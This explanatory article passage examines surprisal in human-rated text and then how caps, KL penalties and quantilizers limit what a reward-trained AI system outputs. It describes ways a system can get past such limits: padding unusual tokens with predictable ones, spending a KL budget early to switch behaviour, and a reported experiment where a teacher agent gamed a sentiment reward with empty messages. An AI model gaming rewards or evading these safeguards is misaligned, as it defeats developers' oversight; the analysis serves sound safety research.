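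The paper doesn't investigate the cause. Meister and colleagues, in their 2022 study of the probability–quality paradox, propose that people expect a text to carry a certain amount of information, and find it boring if it carries too little and hard to follow if it carries too much. Their "expected information hypothesis" predicts that text will seem human-like when its total surprisal is close to the entropy of human language, which is the average surprisal of a whole human text. If a model approximates human language well, its own entropy should be close to that value.

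To test this, they used two models from 2019, GPT-2 and BART. GPT-2 was trained further on stories, and BART on news summaries. They generated texts by random sampling, nucleus sampling, beam search and several other methods. For each method and task, five people rated 200 texts from 0 to 7, judging stories on fluency and naturalness, and summaries on quality and accuracy.

For every story prompt or news article, the researchers also drew 100 random samples from the model to estimate the expected total surprisal and its standard deviation for that input. The test therefore resembles ranking a text among samples from the same prompt. If the samples follow a bell curve, about 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of the expected value. The human text and the three best-rated generated texts fell within that range significantly more often than random samples did. Texts inside the range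 also had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside it.

This is good evidence that people tend to dislike the lowest-surprisal texts, but it barely tests whether they also dislike texts with too much surprisal. Nearly all the generation methods favour probable tokens, and fewer than 5% of the rated texts had a surprisal above the range. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge that region properly. A rule that rejected only texts with too little surprisal might have predicted the ratings almost as well.

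Texts below the range come disproportionately from greedy decoding and beam search, so people may have disliked their repetition rather than their low surprisal. Comparing texts with and without repetitive loops from the same generation method would help separate the two causes.

### Why there might be a best level of surprisal

The idea that people prefer a particular amount of information comes from psycholinguistics. Speakers want to communicate quickly, but putting too much information into one word increases the risk of misunderstanding. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers therefore spread information fairly evenly over what they say.

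An optional word such as "that" can spread information more evenly across a sentence. Suppose a speaker has said "She knew" and is about to start a new clause. Learning that a clause is starting gives the listener 6 bits of information, and learning its first word gives another 4. Without "that", the clause's first word carries all 10 bits. With it, "that" carries 6 bits and the next word carries 4, so the peak is lower but the total is the same.

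Meister and colleagues use this hypothesis to justify locally typical sampling, which keeps each token's surprisal close to the entropy at that step. They also cite research across languages that found a trade-off between information content and speech rate, as if speakers aimed for a roughly constant flow of information.

Evenly spread surprisal differs from surprisal close to the entropy. After "Yours" at the end of a letter, the entropy is low and so is the surprisal of "sincerely". The word is locally typical, but it carries much less information than the words around it, so the information isn't spread evenly. The expected information hypothesis is weaker than either condition because it concerns only the sequence's total information. Evidence for one of the three therefore doesn't necessarily support the others.

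The main evidence for local typicality in human writing is that the difference between surprisal and entropy is centred near zero. Training tends to produce this result whatever people prefer, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. If the average surprisal of human text were higher than the model's average entropy, the model would be overconfident, and slightly flattening all its distributions would improve its predictions. If it were lower, sharpening them would help. Training removes most of this error, so a well-trained model should have an average difference near zero on text like its training data. Meister and colleagues measured the difference on the kinds of text their models were trained on.

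Random samples from a model, including incoherent ones, also have an average difference of zero. A stronger test would be whether surprisals stay closer to the entropy in human text than in the model's own samples. If they do, people avoid both very predictable and very surprising words more than the model predicts.

### Do people prefer locally typical text?

If people find locally typical text more natural, they should give it higher ratings. Meister and colleagues tested this on stories from two sizes of GPT-2 and on news summaries from BART. Five crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5, judging stories on fluency, coherence and interest, and summaries on fluency and relevance. They rated 200 texts per method and task.

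The table gives average ratings for some of the methods. Top-k sampling, one of the alternatives, draws only from the k most probable tokens.

| Source of the text | Stories, GPT-2 medium | Stories, GPT-2 large | Summaries, BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 4.12 | 4.39 | 4.31 |
| Beam search | – | – | 4.35 |
| Pure sampling | 4.13 | 4.36 | 4.29 |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.9 | 4.09 | 4.36 | 4.26 |
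| Top-k sampling, k = 30 | 4.13 | 4.36 | 4.31 |
| Mirostat | 4.12 | 4.40 | – |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 4.38 | 4.27 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.32 |

(The paper labels the first set of story ratings as GPT-2 large, but they match its detailed figures for GPT-2 medium. The ratings for GPT-2 large in the table are averages of the three criteria in those detailed figures.)

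In the paper's main story results, the nine generation methods have average ratings from 4.09 to 4.15, with locally typical sampling the highest. Each average has a standard error of 0.02, so if all nine methods were equally good, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.06 between the highest and lowest, which matches the observed gap. The average ratings for summaries range from 4.25 to 4.35, also close to the spread expected by chance given their standard error of 0.03. With GPT-2 large, Mirostat ranks highest instead of locally typical sampling.

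The ratings therefore don't show that people prefer locally typical text, and they limit how large any advantage could be on this scale. In the main story results, locally typical sampling at τ = 0.2 scored 0.02 higher than pure sampling, with a margin of error of about ±0.06. Meister and colleagues describe their method as on a par with or better than the other sampling methods, but the ratings support only "on a par".

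The scale may also have been too coarse to detect real differences. Stories from GPT-2 medium received about the same ratings as stories by people, although one of the paper's examples of pure sampling includes the phrase "sadistic rec thunking of time stopping magic circle". In the team's other study, raters ranked the human text first or tied for first in 63% of cases. That study had different raters, criteria and methods, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different result.

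The summary ratings are a problem for the expected information hypothesis. Beam search had the highest average rating, slightly above human authors, even though its summaries had a perplexity of only 1.39 under the model that generated them. This is about 0.5 bits per token, compared with 2.7 for pure sampling and 3.4 for human summaries. Low surprisal did not visibly hurt ratings in this task. Readers may want the most predictable summary because a summary has to follow its article closely, whereas a predictable story is dull. Ratings from one task may therefore be a poor guide to the right level of surprisal for another.

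Locally typical sampling had a clearer advantage in avoiding repetition, which the researchers measured automatically. Most values of τ produced stories about as repetitive as human ones, while many settings of nucleus and top-k sampling produced more repetitive ones. This makes the method easier to tune, even if people don't rate its best output more highly.

Another automatic measure, MAUVE, compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human texts. In the main story results, locally typical sampling at τ = 0.2 had the highest human rating but the lowest MAUVE score, 0.78, compared with 0.96 at τ = 0.95. The difference in ratings is too small to mean much, but the difference in MAUVE is large. So a collection of texts can look noticeably different from human writing even when readers rate the individual texts just as highly.

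### Beyond sentences and short passages

There is little evidence for longer texts or for current models. The studies of stories and summaries used models from 2019, and the sentence studies used models from 2023 or earlier. Newer research on acceptability also includes work on single sentences. For example, *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures* (Poliak, Chen and Gibson, 2025) is about questions like "What did Mary whine that John bought?"

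Results for single sentences may not carry over to the same sentences in a longer text. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated sentences on their own and within a document. The ratings covered a narrower range when people saw the document. Averaging sentence-level scores over a page could therefore exaggerate how much readers care about each sentence.

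Current assistants also have lower entropy than the models in these studies, because of alignment tuning. An assistant's best-rated answers could differ in surprisal from its typical ones, and the older studies can't show whether they do.

A useful experiment would collect ratings for texts of several hundred to several thousand tokens generated by a current model. It would need to include equal numbers of texts above and below the expected surprisal, and record repetition separately. It should also cover tasks with different goals, because the results for summaries and stories suggest that no single level of surprisal is best for both.

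## What happens when the score limits what an AI system may output?

Developers often train an AI system to earn a high reward, a number that another program calculates from each output. The reward only approximates what the developers want, so a system that pursues it hard can do something strange or harmful. One proposed safeguard is to penalize or block outputs that are unlikely under a trusted reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the usual form of this safeguard is unreliable. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had earlier proposed another form, the quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes it as a compromise between a human and a system that maximizes its goal.

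How well the safeguard works depends on which quantity the developer limits. The reference model assigns an output y probability p(y), and the system assigns it probability π(y). The distribution π is the system's policy.

### Caps on surprisal

The simplest limit is a cap on an output's total surprisal under the reference model. If ordinary text averages 3 bits per token, a cap of 1,500 bits blocks ordinary outputs longer than 500 tokens but still allows short gibberish. A system trained under this cap will learn to write short outputs, which can still be unsafe.

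A cap on average bits per token allows long outputs, but the system can meet it by padding strange tokens with predictable ones. An output with 100 tokens at 10 bits and 900 at 2.22 bits averages 3 bits. If the padding is repetitive, at 0.1 bits per token, the system needs only 242 tokens of it to bring the same 100 strange tokens down to that average. Scoring the output in windows would reveal a solid block of strange tokens, but the system could put one 10-bit token after every nine at 2.22 bits, so that every ten tokens average 3 bits.

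A two-sided typicality limit blocks loops, but it can still pass a system that always gives the same output. Suppose a system should imitate 1,000 tosses of the coin that lands heads three times out of four, but always outputs the same irregular sequence with 750 heads. The sequence's surprisal is exactly the expected 811 bits, so it passes, although the reference coin would produce it only about once in 10²⁴⁴ attempts. To detect the problem, the developer has to check how often the system gives each output.

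### Penalizing expected surprisal

Instead of blocking outputs, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward during training. If the penalty is β times the surprisal, the system maximizes the average of

R(y) + β log₂ p(y)

where R(y) is the reward. Each output has a fixed value here, so the system gets the highest average by always giving the output with the highest value. When all outputs earn the same reward, that output is the mode. For the coin it is all heads, and for a language model it can be an empty text.

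*When to use quantilization* makes the same criticism of agents that maximize a mixture of reward and log-probability. These agents tend to settle on one fixed action, which can do unlimited harm if the reward doesn't account for that harm.

### Why KL divergence doesn't favour the mode

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy to the reference model corrects this by subtracting the policy's own entropy:

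KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) log₂ (π(y)/p(y)) = −Σ π(y) log₂ p(y) − H(π)

The sum runs over all outputs, the first term on the right is the expected surprisal under the reference model, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. For 1,000 tosses of the biased coin, four policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Expected surprisal (bits) | Own entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always all heads | 415 | 0 | 415 |
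| A coin that lands heads 90% of the time | 574 | 469 | 105 |
| The reference coin | 811 | 811 | 0 |
| Always the same sequence with 750 heads | 811 | 0 | 811 |

A penalty on expected surprisal favours the policy that always outputs heads. Penalizing KL divergence instead favours matching the reference coin, and also penalizes a system that always repeats one typical sequence.

The reference model is always the best policy under a KL penalty alone. To prove it, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p(y)/π(y) gives

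−ln 2 × KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) ln (p(y)/π(y)) ≤ Σ π(y) (p(y)/π(y) − 1) = Σ p(y) − Σ π(y) ≤ 0

The sums cover the outputs that the policy can produce. The probabilities of these outputs add up to 1 under π and to at most 1 under p, which gives the last step. KL divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if the two models give every output the same probability.

With a reward, the system maximizes its average reward minus β times the KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. With KL divergence in natural logarithms, the result is

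π*(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

If the reward is constant, the formula gives the reference model. If one output earns 5β more reward than another, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by e⁵ (about 148), whatever their lengths. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

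### Limiting the ratio

The KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/p(y), which avoids the problem of tiny probabilities. If an ordinary page has a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ under the reference model and 2⁻¹⁴⁹⁸ under the system, the ratio is 4. Both probabilities are tiny because the page is long, but the effect of length cancels out in the ratio, as it does when a likelihood ratio compares two models.

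A quantilizer limits this ratio directly. It ranks the reference model's outputs by reward and draws at random from the top fraction q. In the definition that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses, every output above the cut-off gets probability p(y)/q and every output below it gets zero. An output that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability remains. So for every output,

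π(y) ≤ p(y)/q

A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% can therefore make a sequence at most 100 times as likely as it is under the reference model, whatever the sequence's length. It can raise the probability of the ordinary 500-token page from 10⁻⁴⁵² to at most 10⁻⁴⁵⁰.

The bound also covers any group of outputs, because probabilities add. If one in a million of the reference model's outputs is a fraudulent letter, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's outputs will be. MIRI states the result in terms of expected cost, which is at most 100 times the reference model's when sampling from the top 1%, and at most 10 times when sampling from the top 10%.

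With 1,000 tosses of the biased coin and a margin of 0.1 bits, about four in a million ordinary sequences fall outside the typical set. The group bound implies that a quantilizer sampling from the top 1% can raise this share to at most 0.04%, even if its reward is the number of heads. Limiting the ratio for whole outputs therefore keeps nearly all long outputs typical, but requiring outputs to be typical doesn't limit the ratio.

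A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 outputs from the reference model and picking one at random from the ten with the highest reward. Still, no output becomes more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference model. In best-of-N sampling, a common method that always takes the highest-scoring of N outputs, the limit is N times.

Even when the ratio is small, the chosen outputs may not be good. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the true reward can rise and then fall as selection gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes this problem in best-of-N to reward models that are accurate only on typical samples. It proposes lowering the reward of responses whose reward estimates are uncertain, without forcing the selected outputs closer to the reference model.

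### What an average ratio lets through

KL divergence averages the log ratio, so it can stay small even when a few outputs have an enormous ratio. A top-1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Another system could have a KL divergence of only about 5.9 bits and still make one particular output about 10¹⁷⁹ times as likely. It would copy the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise give that output, which has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ under the reference model.

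*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when a reward would encourage such a policy. It considers rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger. Suppose an output with no real value mistakenely earns a reward of a million, and the reference model produces it once in a trillion attempts. A system that produces it once in 10,000 attempts gains 100 in average reward for a KL divergence of about 0.0025 bits. The paper proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach any average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the reference model. A top-1% quantilizer could produce the worthless output at most once in 10 billion attempts.

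The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly appeared to have light tails. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences but found no way to exploit one of the models at low KL divergence. Using the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence (about 19 bits) and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They prove that, in contrast to the heavy-tailed case, weakening the KL penalty can make real value arbitrarily high if errors are light-tailed and independent of an output's real value. They doubt that errors are independent of value in practice, so the experiment is only mildly reassuring.

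### Whole outputs and single tokens

A limit on each token constrains the whole sequence only weakly, because the per-token factors multiply. If the system may make every token up to 1.01 times as likely as the reference model does, a sequence of 1,000 tokens can become 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. At 10,000 tokens the factor is about 10⁴³. To keep the factor for 1,000 tokens at or below 100, the limit per token would have to be about 1.0046.

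The same compounding affects a system that makes several decisions in a row. If it samples from the top 1% at each of ten decisions, a particular series of actions can become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, under an assumption about how costs at different steps relate. It also gives an algorithm that finds the policy in a reasonable time.

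Some training methods use a ratio per token for another purpose. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces GSPO, which compares the model being trained with the slightly older version that wrote the training samples. For a response of n tokens, it uses

s = (π_new(y) / π_old(y))^(1/n)

The score s is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and the method ignores updates that would push it outside a chosen range. Dividing the log ratio by the number of tokens, n, keeps a few tokens from causing large swings in s and lets one range work for responses of every length. This helps keep training stable, but s is a poor measure of how far the new model has moved. When s is 1.01, the new model is 2.7 times as likely as the old one to produce a given response of 100 tokens, and about 21,000 times as likely to produce one of 1,000.

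Normalizing the ratio by length has drawbacks even in training. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the normalized ratio no longer corrects exactly for the difference between the two models. *ReSPO* (2026) adds that responses with the same average log ratio get the same weight, however much their total log ratios differ, and proposes a method based on the unnormalized ratio. Neither paper is about keeping outputs safe. The older version of the model that GSPO uses for comparison is also not a trusted reference, because it keeps changing during training.

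### Unusual outputs and harmful outputs

A sequence of 100 random digits has a surprisal of 332 bits if the reference model gives each digit a probability of 1/10. It is harmless, but a cap of 300 bits would block it. A limit on the ratio allows it as long as the system chooses the digits uniformly at random, because the system and the reference model then give the sequence the same probability.

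Correct answers are harder to allow. Suppose a system always gives the right 100-digit product of two large numbers, while the reference model can only guess at the digits. The KL divergence is again 332 bits, and the ratio is 10¹⁰⁰. A top-1% quantilizer could give the right answer with probability at most 10⁻⁹⁸. The limit blocks the answer because the reference model can't do the calculation. It would also block a cure or a proof that the reference model has almost no chance of finding.

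But harmful outputs can be typical. A fluent fraudulent letter may have the same average surprisal as an honest one. If the reference model writes such a letter 30% of the time when asked, a limit of 100 on the ratio allows the system to write it every time. Short decisions can also do a lot of damage with little divergence from the reference model. If the reference model would approve each payment with probability 1/2, a system that approves every payment has a KL divergence of only 1 bit per decision.

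A defender of the proposal can reply that the limit bounds risk relative to the reference model and isn't meant to classify outputs as harmful or harmless. If the reference model rarely causes some kind of harm, the system won't cause it much more often, even if nobody thought of that harm in advance. This is an advantage over a filter, which can only catch what its developers built it to detect.

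How much protection a quantilizer gives depends on the reference model's own risk and on how often people use the system. A top-1% quantilizer can make a harm up to 100 times as likely as it is under the reference model. At ten million outputs a day, a harm that the reference model causes once in a million outputs would occur about ten times a day, and up to 1,000 times with the quantilizer. If the reference model causes the harm in more than 1% of its outputs, the bound is above 100% and gives no guarantee.

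The guarantee about harm also assumes that the unmeasured part of an action's value can be very bad but not very good. Carey shows that without a limit on unmeasured benefits, a quantilizer has no guaranteed performance. A few hugely beneficial actions could make the reference model acceptable on average despite frequent losses, and the quantilizer might drop those actions.

In Carey's experiments with three simple control tasks and games, quantilizers did better than systems that only maximized the flawed reward, but they didn't reliably beat plain imitation of the demonstrations. The strictest quantilizer clearly beat imitation in one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The learned quantilizers only approximated the ideal ones, which may explain part of this shortfall.

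### When the reference model only imitates people

Cohen and colleagues object that people usually trust certain human behaviour, not the reference model trained to predict it. Training makes that behaviour probable under the model, but the model may also assign high probability to things a person wouldn't do.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model of their behavior gives it a probability of 1%. The model still predicts them well, losing only about 0.014 bits each time. A system that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes the action that they never take.

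Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any explanation of how people behave, and build a second program that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then switches to maximizing the reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
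3. Until the event occurs, both programs predict equally well, so no amount of past data reduces the second one's relative weight.
4. When the event occurs, the predictor therefore gives the switch a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), and a system can make the switch for a KL divergence of at most Δ bits.

If Δ is 20, the switch adds at most 20 bits to the total KL divergence, however long the system runs afterwards. Averaged per token, that is at most 0.02 bits over 1,000 tokens and 0.0002 over 100,000, so a limit on the average would barely restrict the switch. More training data helps only by making simple new events scarcer, which Cohen and colleagues show happens extremely slowly. The theorem proves that such a policy exists within the limit, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training would find it.

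To see whether something similar happens in practice, they trained a system to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, played the student and also served as the reference model. The reward was a small sentiment model's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits), which the system could not exceed by design.

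With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides were silent, the model predicted more silence. The system used much of its budget on the first few empty messages and very little afterwards. With 10 nats, it did the same with moderate success. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, chose the reference model's teacher over the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

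A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who kept answering a student with silence, so the model probably overestimated the probability of this behaviour. When they made the conversations longer but kept the total budget the same, the share of empty messages stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the KL divergence per token fell. They advise developers to consider total KL divergence.

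The experiment supports the claim that a system can change its behaviour lastingly by incurring one early penalty. However, the final comparison included only six trained systems, and the resulting behaviour, silence, is far from a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test their claim that the behaviour with nearly the highest reward tends to be simple.

They propose changing the reference model rather than replacing KL divergence with another distance. The new reference model would give each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of human behaviour gives it. Total variation distance, which measures how much probability the system has moved, would be worse than KL divergence, because a limit of 1% lets the system put 1% of its probability on any output, including one that the reference model would never give.

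Suppose two explanations remain plausible. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The cautious model uses the lower of the two probabilities for each action, which is 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, and the remaining 0.3 is the probability that it asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, no action is more probable under this model than it is for people, so a KL limit relative to the model is at least as strict as one relative to people. Cohen and colleagues call this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". When they proposed it, nobody knew how to compute such a model efficiently. Even with an efficient method, a system limited this way may be unable to do things far beyond human ability.

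### Newer experiments with KL penalties

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a KL penalty prevents harmful changes without preventing useful ones. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers trained open models on four such datasets, covering code, law, medicine and security, and added the KL penalty to discourage the models from moving away from the original, safe model.

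The penalty effectively prevented the broader misbehaviour, and the answers stayed coherent. But models trained with it did badly on a harmless synthetic arithmetic task that required them to behave very differently from before. Kaczér and colleagues note that the penalty applies regardless of the kind of change. This is a milder form of the 100-digit product problem. The evidence is indirect, because the penalty compared the models' predictions on the training examples and didn't limit whole outputs.

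A penalty that changes over time might reduce the conflict. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that pick up unwanted traits from seemingly unrelated training data. It uses a KL penalty that weakens during training, and examines how the penalty's timing and strength affect both the unwanted traits and the learning of the intended task.

The best overall method in the study by Kaczér and colleagues used average surprisal to choose training data instead of limiting the model. They mixed safe examples into the training data, selecting those whose answers had a much higher average surprisal under deliberately misaligned models than under the safe one. The score is the difference between the two averages divided by the safe model's average plus a small constant. The constant prevents short answers with a very low average under the safe model from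 dominating the ranking. Refusals also ranked very highly, and training on them led to more incoherent answers to general questions, so they removed answers with words such as "sorry" near the beginning.
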